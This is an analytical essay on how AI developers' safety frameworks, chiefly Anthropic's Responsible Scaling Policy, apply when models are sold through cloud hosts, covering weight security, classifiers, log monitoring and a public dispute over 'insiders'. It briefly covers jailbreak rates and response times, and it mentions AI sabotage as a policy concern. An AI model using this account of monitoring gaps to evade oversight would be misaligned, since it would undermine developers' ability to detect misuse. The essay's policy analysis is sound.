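# How frontier safety frameworks define deployment through cloud partners

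## How cloud platforms serve frontier models, and what safety frameworks promise

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and several other developers have since done the same. In these documents, the companies state what they will test, protect and make public before and after they deploy a powerful model.

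A developer can offer a model in its own app and through its own API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It can also sell the model on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud, where another company may own the machines, run the model and deal with the customer. Whether the developer's safety promises still apply there depends on how its framework uses the word "deploy", which differs from one framework to the next. California, New York and the European Union now have their own legal definitions of the term.

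### Thresholds, safeguards and reports

In most frameworks, the developer picks a few dangerous capabilities and sets a capability threshold for each, which is the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable without extra protection. A model crosses a typical biological weapons threshold if it could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a pathogen or toxin that could kill on a large scale. The developer tests new models against its thresholds. If a model crosses one, or if the tests cannot rule that out, the developer commits to putting matching safeguards in place, and it publishes a report on the tests and safeguards, often called a "system card" or "risk report".

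Some safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections first activated in May 2025, therefore included security measures. As quoted in Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), the policy at the time required Anthropic to check that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope included hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

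Other safeguards deal with people who only send requests and have no access to the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and because that training is part of the weights, every copy of the model keeps it. But a classifier is a separate model that reads prompts and answers and flags or blocks the dangerous ones, so it protects only the traffic routed through it. Monitoring requires stored logs and someone entitled to examine them, and banning a customer requires control over their account.

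Developers of the strongest models have come to rely on logs. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. For example, a company with a classifier but no logs can block a single harmful question, but it will struggle to notice when five accounts each ask part of it.

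### Four serving arrangements

A product's name does not reliably indicate which company runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Anthropic's Claude models in two forms, each run by a different company.

Claude in Amazon Bedrock is host-operated, meaning that the cloud company, or host, runs the model on its own systems. AWS says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that it keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. Anthropic likewise says in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that its personnel have no access to the infrastructure that answers requests. So AWS holds a working copy of the weights. AWS also runs automated abuse detection and, under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, may suspend customers who break the rules or do not answer its enquiries.

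Anthropic keeps some control over the use of its models on Bedrock. Customers need its approval to raise their quota above five million input tokens (word fragments) a minute. Its most capable models also have special rules, listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, that "follow the model" onto every cloud. Anthropic says its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic. Since its staff cannot reach the Bedrock machines, the most likely reading is that Anthropic supplies the classifiers and AWS runs them, but neither company explains the division of labour in these documents.

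Control of the Bedrock logs has already changed once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With every earlier Claude model, that data had stayed inside AWS. AWS has since dropped the transfer. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the company now keeps the prompts and outputs of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, may review them itself, and does not share them with the developer. Anthropic still describes retained data on all platforms as protected by its own security programme, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's terms. AWS's account is the more reliable one on what its own servers store.

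A developer can still get the logs when the host operates its model, though. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates one version of Claude on its cloud and governs the data. But Google Cloud tells customers they must share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring if they use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 is therefore host-operated on both clouds, and Anthropic gets the logs on one of them, Google Cloud.

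AWS also sells Claude in a second form, which the developer operates. In Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles login, access control and billing. Customers accept Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic sets their rate limits. Anthropic can cut off a user much as it could on its own API, and in practice AWS can too, because the service depends on an AWS account. AWS calls the service a third-party offering and excludes it from its standard compliance certifications.

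In mid-2026, AWS still warned customers that their requests might go to Anthropic's primary cloud. For workspaces created since September 18, 2026, Anthropic runs the model on AWS infrastructure. A promise to protect the weights therefore has to account for AWS's data centers, even where AWS has no part in answering requests.

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Azure hardware and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates the service under both, although customers buy it in Microsoft's portal and pay through Azure. The Fable and Mythos models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure. With Azure hosting, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review, while the classifier scores go to Anthropic's own systems. Google sells both an "Anthropic managed" and a "Google managed" Claude, so "Claude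 on Google Cloud" can mean either.

Where the developer owns the cloud, one corporate group fills every role, but its commercial contracts can still limit what it sees. Google trains the Gemini models and sells them on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the current name for Vertex AI, as Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* shows. It holds the weights, runs the classifiers, may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, and can suspend or terminate a customer's access. By default, Google Cloud exempts customers from that logging if they have a Google Cloud Master Agreement rather than its standard online terms. Stricter rules apply to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log that model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it stores them inside the customer's environment. For master-agreement customers, it has no default right to have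 people review them.

In the arrangement that gives the developer the least control, the customer installs the weights. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, calls this private deployment. The customer manages the infrastructure, either on its own premises or in rented cloud space, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* explains that the customer uses a licence to access a registry, downloads a package containing the model, and may then copy it into an air-gapped system, one with no outside connection. Cohere advertises in *Private deployments* that it has "zero access to the data you process". Any filtering or monitoring beyond what Cohere built into the package is therefore up to the customer. Cohere can refuse further downloads, but it cannot remotely switch off a copy in an air-gapped system.

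According to its *Deployment Options*, Cohere also sells access through its own platform and through cloud AI services. Google Cloud installs Gemini models in customers' data centres, including air-gapped ones. A single developer's framework may therefore have to cover several arrangements at once.

| Arrangement | Example | Who holds the weights | Who runs the filters | Who sees the logs | Who can cut off a user |
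|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-operated | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS; Anthropic's classifiers also apply to its most capable models | AWS | AWS; Anthropic also claims enforcement over its most capable models |
| Developer-operated, sold by a cloud | Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS hardware for newer workspaces | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS sees login and billing data | Anthropic; AWS through the customer's account |
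| Developer's own cloud | Gemini on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google, within limits that depend on the contract | Google |
| Weights in the customer's environment | Cohere private deployment | The customer | The customer | The customer | The customer; Cohere can refuse new downloads |

The developer keeps its own copy of the weights in every case. The entries for logs are the most likely to change. Anthropic is introducing an option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems will still check for misuse, but the warnings will go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee will need to read anything. Until the option is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention, so nobody will have logs to search for those accounts. On Bedrock, this arrangement is available through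 December 31, 2026.

### Four questions and a hypothetical model

Suppose a developer tests a new model, M, and finds that it crosses the developer's biological-weapons threshold. On day 0 the developer releases M on its own API with its full set of safeguards. On day 14 M becomes available on a host-operated cloud, and the host keeps the logs. These details are ordinary: new Claude models typically reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's API, while Bedrock follows its own release schedule, and AWS keeps the logs of the Fable models on Bedrock.

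Four questions establish what a framework requires of M's developer on day 14:

1. Release: does offering the model through a host trigger testing and approval?
2. Safeguards: must misuse protections run there?
3. Security: do duties to protect the weights cover the host's data centres?
4. Reporting: must public reports cover that channel?

The developer can easily answer questions about release, since it tested M before day 0 and the model has not changed. If the framework requires approval only for a model's first release, the developer needs no new approval when M opens on the host's cloud on day 14. If it requires approval for each deployment and counts a host's platform as one, the developer has to review what differs there, such as which classifiers run, how long logs are kept, and who reads them. The wording would matter far more if M opened on the host's cloud first, because a framework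 that covers only the developer's own products would then let it go on sale without approval.

Some safeguards apply to users' accounts rather than to the model. If a user of the developer's API starts asking how to make a pathogen more transmissible, the developer may detect this and close the account, but the same person can then sign up with the host. M still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but the ban does not carry over unless the two companies share customer information, and the developer cannot search logs it does not hold. A developer that has promised that M will be hard to misuse wherever it is sold must therefore use contracts to secure the safeguards it cannot apply itself. A developer that has promised only an activity, such as monitoring its own API, keeps that promise even if the person continues making the same requests through the host.

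Security depends on where copies of the weights are stored, regardless of who answers the requests. By day 14, M's weights are on the host's machines, probably at more than one site. Habryka inferred from the long list of regions where Amazon and Google offer Claude that its weights are in many of their data centres. The inference is reasonable, but the list overstates the number because a request made in one region may be processed in another. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions for Claude in Bedrock, and this can happen in many of them. Even a few sites raise the question of whether the developer's duty ends at its own systems, and whether the host's staff count among the attackers it has promised to resist.

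Reporting is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose the developer publishes its report on M on day 0 and describes the filters and monitoring on its API. The description may be accurate, but from day 14 it no longer fits all of M's users. A framework might require the developer to add that another company now keeps the logs and reviews them under its own terms, or it might treat the report as finished once the model is released. A similar change happened on Bedrock between June and November 2026, when AWS took over reviewing Fable 5 prompts from Anthropic without a model change that would prompt a new report.

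## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to February 2026: the clause on third-party environments

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to ensure that its "distribution partners" followed its safety protocols when using or licensing its models (Anthropic, 2023). Each partner's contract needed a mechanism to hold the partner to "the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic". Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced this requirement with a clause on "third-party environments", which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet its standards on a partner's systems. The clause lasted until February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 took effect without it.

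### Version 1.0: contracts with distribution partners

Anthropic did not define "distribution partner", but a cloud company that licenses Claude and sells access to it fits the description. The contract requirement applied at every AI Safety Level (ASL), so it already covered partners selling Claude 2, Anthropic's current model at the time. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.

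What the contracts had to cover is less clear. Anthropic referred to binding "the partner's use of Anthropic models", which could be limited to what the partner's own staff do with them. The wider reading is more plausible, because the same paragraph mentions licensing and "all applications of our technology". Anthropic also said that the policy did not change its existing offerings beyond practices it already followed, so it may have thought its existing contracts were sufficient. It published no contract alongside the policy, so outsiders could not check what the contracts covered.

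The detailed measures also mention partners. Anthropic reported that Claude.ai, its own API and its distribution partners already used a classifier to spot harmful prompts and answers. For future ASL-3 models, it promised automated detection of misuse in internal use, both at Anthropic and at its partners. It also wanted those models' inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days, though the customer could keep them "in their cloud account". Anthropic's 2026 option for customers to hold their own monitoring data is similar.

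The ASL-3 security plans were harder to reconcile with cloud sales. Anthropic wanted storage of sensitive weights to be "centralized and restricted", with software limits such as blocking third-party services from accessing the weights directly. On Bedrock, though, AWS holds a working copy of the weights and runs the model. Anthropic didn't have to reconcile the two while version 1.0 was in force, because none of its models reached ASL-3 in that period.

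### Version 2.0: a duty to document

In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), each ASL-3 standard became a list of criteria that Anthropic had to satisfy before deploying a model above the threshold. The Deployment Standard, which covered misuse, required threat modelling, several layers of defence, red-teaming (tests in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model), rapid fixes, monitoring, and rules for trusted users. The Security Standard, which covered theft of the weights, required threat modelling, security controls, and audits.

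Both lists end with the same requirement that Anthropic document "how all relevant models will meet the criteria above", even when they run in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards".

This wording makes availability on a partner's cloud a form of deployment. Anthropic did not define "deployment" in its glossary, but in the clause it refers to models "deployed in" a partner's environment, and elsewhere it calls its major contracts "deployment partnerships".

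It is harder to say how much protection the clause guarantees. Read literally, it only requires documentation in Anthropic's Safeguards Report. According to Anthropic's glossary, that report covers the "planned implementation" of safeguards and evidence that they should work, so a good plan might be enough to satisfy the clause.

The surrounding text supports a stronger reading, that Anthropic must both document how its models will meet the criteria on partners' platforms and ensure that they do. The documentation is one of the things Anthropic must produce to show that its measures make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic cannot truthfully explain how a model will meet a criterion on a host's platform if the model will not meet it there, and it has promised to restrict deployment if it cannot make the full case.

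Even on this reading, Anthropic does not have to provide the same safeguards everywhere. If a host reviewed logs with its own staff and software and Anthropic never saw them, Anthropic could still meet the monitoring criterion by showing that the host would notice serious misuse in time. If the host reviewed nothing, Anthropic would have to meet the criterion another way or keep the model off that platform.

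Anthropic also largely judged its own compliance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the document existed without checking whether the host's safeguards worked.

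The old contract requirement gave Anthropic something to enforce against a partner, but under version 1.0 Anthropic did not have to show that the partner's "similar" measures worked. Whether the new requirement was weaker depends on which of these matters more. In version 2.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer still had to review major contracts for consistency with the policy, but Anthropic no longer said what those contracts must contain. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the ASL-3 requirements had become less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, but did not mention distribution partners.

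Anthropic may not yet have known how to provide equal protection on every platform. In non-binding plans for its ASL-3 safeguards, published alongside version 2.0, it listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among the subjects that still needed research. Its examples of general access were "Claude.ai and our API", both of which it operates itself.

The clause then stayed the same through two revisions. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) mainly revised the capability thresholds. Version 2.2 (May 14, 2025) changed which insiders the Security Standard covers, which later contributed to a dispute over cloud providers' staff.

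### Whether a Bedrock customer is Anthropic's customer

In version 2.2, Anthropic says Deployment Standards are meant to ensure safe use by external users, meaning "our users and customers", and by its own employees. A company that uses Claude through Bedrock deals mainly with AWS, so one could argue that it is AWS's customer and falls outside the definition of external users.

Under the contracts, however, a Bedrock customer is a customer of both AWS and Anthropic. AWS states in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* that users of a listed model accept the seller's licence agreement. For Claude, that agreement is a set of commercial terms between Anthropic and the company using the service, called the "Customer". The terms are dated August 18, 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force. Anthropic had already used the same structure in its terms for Google's Vertex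 platform in March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024) and for Bedrock that September (Anthropic, 2024).

It is less clear whether the standard covers people who use that customer's products. If a hospital builds an app on Bedrock, the hospital has accepted Anthropic's terms, but a nurse who types a question into the app probably has not. Anthropic lists "users" separately from "customers", which suggests that it meant to include people like the nurse. The clause on third-party environments also supports this reading, because it would have little purpose if the standard covered only people who dealt with Anthropic directly.

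### Models below ASL-3

The clause appears only in the ASL-3 standards. In the appendix on ASL-2, Anthropic promises to publish model cards (descriptions of a model's abilities and limits), enforce its usage policy, train models to refuse harmful requests, and use automated detection. The appendix does not mention partners' platforms and no longer includes the 2023 remark that distribution partners used a classifier. On security, Anthropic promises to review its vendors and suppliers regularly and to store weights only on "approved, restricted systems". Both promises could cover a cloud host, but neither requires Anthropic to show that the host's protections are as good as its own.

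Anthropic calls ASL-2 the default standard for all its models and makes no exception for partners' clouds, so a fair reading is that automated detection should apply on Bedrock even without such a clause. But without the clause, nothing obliged Anthropic to work out in writing how it would provide the detection there.

The gap mattered because all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 when version 2.0 took effect. For about seven months, the new clause did not apply to any model on sale, although the earlier contract requirement had applied to all of them.

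| Version | In force from | Rule for partners' platforms | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Contracts must bind partners to the same or similar measures | All |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Anthropic must document how models will meet the ASL-3 criteria | ASL-3 only; none on sale |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Same as 2.0 | ASL-3 only; none on sale |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Same as 2.0 | ASL-3 only, starting with Claude Opus 4 |

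### The activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic deployed with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4 did not come close to the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), so the policy did not require ASL-3 protections for it on any platform.

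In that report, Anthropic lists the measures that meet each criterion, including those for third-party environments. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic says these were "consistent across environments". It also applied uniform access controls, the rules for exempting vetted customers from some of the blocking.

Two other measures did not depend on the platform. Anthropic paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get around a model's safeguards, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. A jailbreak found this way can help Anthropic protect Claude on every platform.

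Anthropic is vaguer about offline monitoring, a slower and more thorough check for misuse that the live classifiers missed. It says this monitoring and the company's rapid response to jailbreaks operated in all environments "with some technical implementation differences". It does not describe the differences or name any cloud company in the entry.

They could have been large on Bedrock. According to InfoQ, AWS kept the prompts and outputs of Claude models inside its own systems until Fable 5 arrived in 2026, so Anthropic's staff could not have searched Bedrock conversations the way they might search those on Anthropic's own API. AWS may have run the monitoring with tools Anthropic supplied, or the checks on Bedrock may have been more limited. The report is consistent with either explanation.

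On security, Anthropic went further than the policy's wording. It wrote that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, protection against insider threats, audit logs, penetration tests and approval controls for access to model deployments. This is closer to the 2023 promise because it sets requirements for partners. But Anthropic does not say whether partners' contracts require these controls, or whether anyone checked that partners had implemented them.

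The list also leaves out a measure that Anthropic describes as one of its more unusual ones. The company had begun to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and security staff would have a better chance of noticing. The limit would not protect another copy that a host keeps in a data centre without one. Anthropic introduces its list with "including", so partners may have had similar limits, but the report gives no evidence that they did.

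Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, contains the fuller argument about misuse. An appendix addresses each criterion of the Deployment Standard, but for third-party environments Anthropic says only that its measures are "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". If so, it met the literal duty to document. The public cannot tell whether the document showed equal protection on Bedrock or explained why weaker monitoring there was acceptable.

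The omission affects the report's central estimate that powerful, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Anthropic based this estimate partly on how hard such jailbreaks are to find. In a public challenge with earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight dangerous questions, but only four of them got answers to all eight. Anthropic also relied on fixing new jailbreaks quickly. It could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and test it in one or two hours, although putting it into production sometimes took days.

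Those figures may not carry over to a partner's platform. If a host has to install each updated classifier on its own machines, a jailbreak could keep working there after Anthropic has blocked it on its own API. Anthropic gives no separate estimate for partners' platforms.

Anthropic said it would keep an inventory of its models across "surfaces" and assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response on each. It would also test whether the safeguards performed consistently across "product surfaces". If it learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic does not define "surface", but the term most likely includes partners' clouds, because Anthropic lists offline monitoring and rapid response among the measures it provides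 in all environments.

### Model M under version 2.2

Suppose Anthropic had developed model M while version 2.2 was in force. M crosses the biological-weapons threshold, so before day 0 Anthropic would have needed a Safeguards Report for each ASL-3 standard and the approval of its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. It would also have had to confirm that M did not need the stricter protections of ASL-4.

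Anthropic does not have to repeat the capability tests when M opens on the host's cloud on day 14, because under the policy new tests depend on how much a model has improved or on whether six months of improvements have accumulated. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer must review the contract with the host if it is a major one.

The Deployment Safeguards Report for Claude Opus 4 also says that the officer would reconsider the safeguards before Anthropic put an existing model on "a novel product surface". M is an existing model by day 14, so the officer has to reconsider the safeguards if "novel" means new for M. If it means new for Anthropic, the host's cloud may not count because Anthropic probably sells older models there already, in which case the listing can go ahead without this check.

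Under version 2.2, a model on a partner's cloud counts as deployed, so Anthropic could not avoid the ASL-3 requirements by offering M there first.

The misuse criteria also apply on the host's cloud. M's classifiers can run there, and the host may keep the logs, since Anthropic promises only "any necessary retention of logs" without saying who must hold them. Anthropic still has to explain how anyone would notice a dangerous user. The policy does not require the two companies to share lists of banned customers, so a ban on Anthropic's API does not necessarily apply on the host's cloud.

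An emergency would be harder to handle on a host-operated cloud. In version 2.2, Anthropic promises to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if nothing else can reduce the risk. It can do this on its own API, but on a host-operated cloud it needs either a technical way to switch the model off or the host's cooperation. The policy does not mention this problem, but a careful Safeguards Report would have to, because the Deployment Standard requires Anthropic to fix serious failures promptly and the clause extends that requirement to the host.

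The Security Standard includes the same clause, so Anthropic must also document how M's weights will be safe from the attackers in scope at every partner site that holds them, including the host's data centres. Fourteen days may be too short to inspect a host's sites for the first time, but Anthropic could rely on an assessment it made for an earlier model if the host's systems have not changed.

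Public reporting is the weakest part. Anthropic promises to release summaries of its capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model". This most naturally means that it releases them once, on day 0, and does not have to publish anything new on day 14. Anthropic must cover the host in its internal report, but it can leave that part out of the public summary, as it did for Claude Opus 4. A customer choosing between Anthropic's API and the host's cloud could not then learn from Anthropic's reports how the monitoring of M differs between them.

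## The dispute over whether cloud providers' staff are Anthropic's insiders

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Habryka posted *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it probably couldn't protect them while those companies held copies in their own data centres. Two Anthropic employees disagreed, and much of the discussion was about who counts as an "insider".

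### Habryka's argument

In the ASL-3 Security Standard of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic divided attackers into those it promised to be "highly protected" against and those it left out of scope.

| Group | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process model weights | Yes |
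| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders compromised by a state | No |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws | No |

Habryka reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
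2. The hosts keep weights that need ASL-3 security in many ordinary data centres.
3. A senior executive at a host could give an espionage team physical access to the machines, and Anthropic probably has no independent way to check who goes near them.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could obtain the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not highly protected against a group that it put in scope, so it is probably breaking its policy.

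The fourth step has only indirect support. Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on the protections a data centre would need against people with physical access. He said most of these protections were not standard practice, and he took the paper's framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's own hosts fell short. This guess is reasonable, but he had no direct knowledge of the hosts' controls. In a postscript, he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were easier to break into than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider range of attackers might succeed there. He said he was "really not confident" of this, and his only evidence was Microsoft's reputation and the concern of another commentator, Miles Brundage.

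Habryka did not think that Anthropic was being especially reckless, and he considered theft by a host unlikely. He guessed, without data or a model, that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with him on Twitter, thought the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers was about zero, because executives could go to prison and the company would suffer permanent damage.

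A low probability of attack reduces the danger but doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because Anthropic had listed the kinds of attacker it would resist without limiting the list to those likely to try. As Habryka pointed out, a rival AI company also has more use for Claude's weights than most companies do, so it would be odd for a promise about corporate espionage to exclude the three hosts without saying so.

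### The insider footnote

Anthropic's defence rested on a footnote to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers, which distinguished two kinds of insider by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has neither persistent nor temporary access to these systems. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request temporary access. The labels don't depend on skill, so a junior engineer who can request access is a sophisticated insider, and a salesperson with expert hacking skills but no access is a basic one.

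Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated ones out of scope. This exclusion dates from May 14, 2025; before then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its page of policy updates. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4 under the standard, and critics asked whether it could have met the earlier version.

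In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it thought the excluded insiders mattered little. For biological and similar weapons, its main worry was that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards, and it thought a widely effective jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. It said the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft did not change the risk much. For models that could do a junior AI researcher's job, it worried mainly about sabotage by the AI, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

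The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a company that stole the weights for commercial reasons might later lose control of them, and a copy could then reach people who do want such weapons. Anthropic presumably put corporate espionage teams in scope for a similar reason, since such teams are unlikely to want biological weapons themselves.

### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". He wrote that the company had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

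This goes beyond the wording of the clause on third-party environments, but it does not resolve Habryka's objection. Anthropic could apply the same standard on every cloud while that standard excluded some of the people who run the cloud. Habryka asked whether a host could extract the weights with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change addressed his concerns.

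Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, made that argument publicly, writing that the threat Habryka described was out of scope and that the May change made this clear. He also doubted that the cloud providers had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current abilities.

Karnofsky thought it natural to class a host's staff as insiders if they have authorised access, and he found support for this in a definition of insider threats published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company already has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them. His main concern at this level of capability was individual terrorists and small groups, and he did not think theft by a host added much to that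 risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly describes the threat from known chemical and biological weapons as coming from individuals or small groups with limited resources, so the company shares Karnofsky's view of the danger. That view is a reason for Anthropic to leave the hosts out of its promise, but it doesn't show that the company had done so.

Habryka replied that he had discussed the policy with 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that he was confident Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He put the chance that a neutral third party would side with him at about 75%. He also quoted AI models that agreed with him, which is weak evidence because a chatbot's answer can depend on the wording of the question. Karnofsky was not persuaded, though he accepted that his own reading might be the unusual one.

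### How many people the exclusion covers

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, but he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He did not show how he reached either figure. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the outsiders who met the definition.

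Habryka was counting people who can reach the machines, because the footnote refers to "access to systems that process model weights", while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights themselves. A data centre manager might be able to enter the room where Claude runs without having permission to access the weights.

Karnofsky then acknowledged the mismatch. He wrote that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights, and that he had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. This weakened his original reply, because if only people with authorised access to the weights are sophisticated insiders, the exclusion does not cover a host's managers and technicians who lack that access, so Anthropic has promised to resist them.

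He accepted this consequence. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against the groups in scope. He included in those groups partners' employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. He added that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

By this point the disagreement was mostly about facts. Another commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, hardware designed so that no AWS employee can reach customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed it and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Habryka doubted that current data centres could withstand a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware. NCC Group's review examined whether staff can get in through AWS's systems, so it does not necessarily address his doubt,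 and it covered only one of the three hosts. Anthropic is best placed to know what controls its partners have, but its employees' assurances were too general for outsiders to check.

### What each reading implies

The discussion produced three possible meanings of "sophisticated insider", with different consequences for the hosts.

| Meaning | Whom it excludes at a host | Is a host's espionage team in scope? |
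|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee with access to systems that process the weights | Nobody | Yes |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | Many technicians and administrators, and perhaps executives | Probably not |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | Probably few people | Yes, unless the team has that authorisation |

If only Anthropic's own employees count as insiders, Anthropic has to show that executives at a cloud provider hosting its model could not arrange the theft of the model's weights. That standard is very demanding when the provider runs the model, and Anthropic might have to keep the model off any cloud that lacks special hardware protections.

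If the exclusion covers anyone with access to the machines, Anthropic has much less to prove, because it need not keep out the people who run the servers, though it must still keep out criminals and the host's ordinary office staff. Its promise would also cover fewer potential thieves as a host gave more people access, which is odd for a security policy. Habryka objected that Anthropic could then hand its weights to a rival's chief executive without breaking its policy. Karnofsky, answering a related point, said Anthropic would still treat misuse of the weights by an excluded person as a security incident. That is reassuring about how Anthropic would react, but it does not commit Anthropic to securing the weights against that person.

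Anthropic's wording favours Habryka's view that insiders are Anthropic's own people. Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", and it justified the May change by referring to the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. Its ASL-2 rules also cover vendors under "supply chain" and the insider risk programme under "workforce".

Some evidence supports the wider meaning. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it listed protection against insider threats among the controls its partners must have, so it recognised that partners have insiders too. A commenter under the post also checked how "insider" is used in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report that Anthropic cites as guidance. The report gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which leaves room for others, but almost all of its discussion of the subject mentions only employees.

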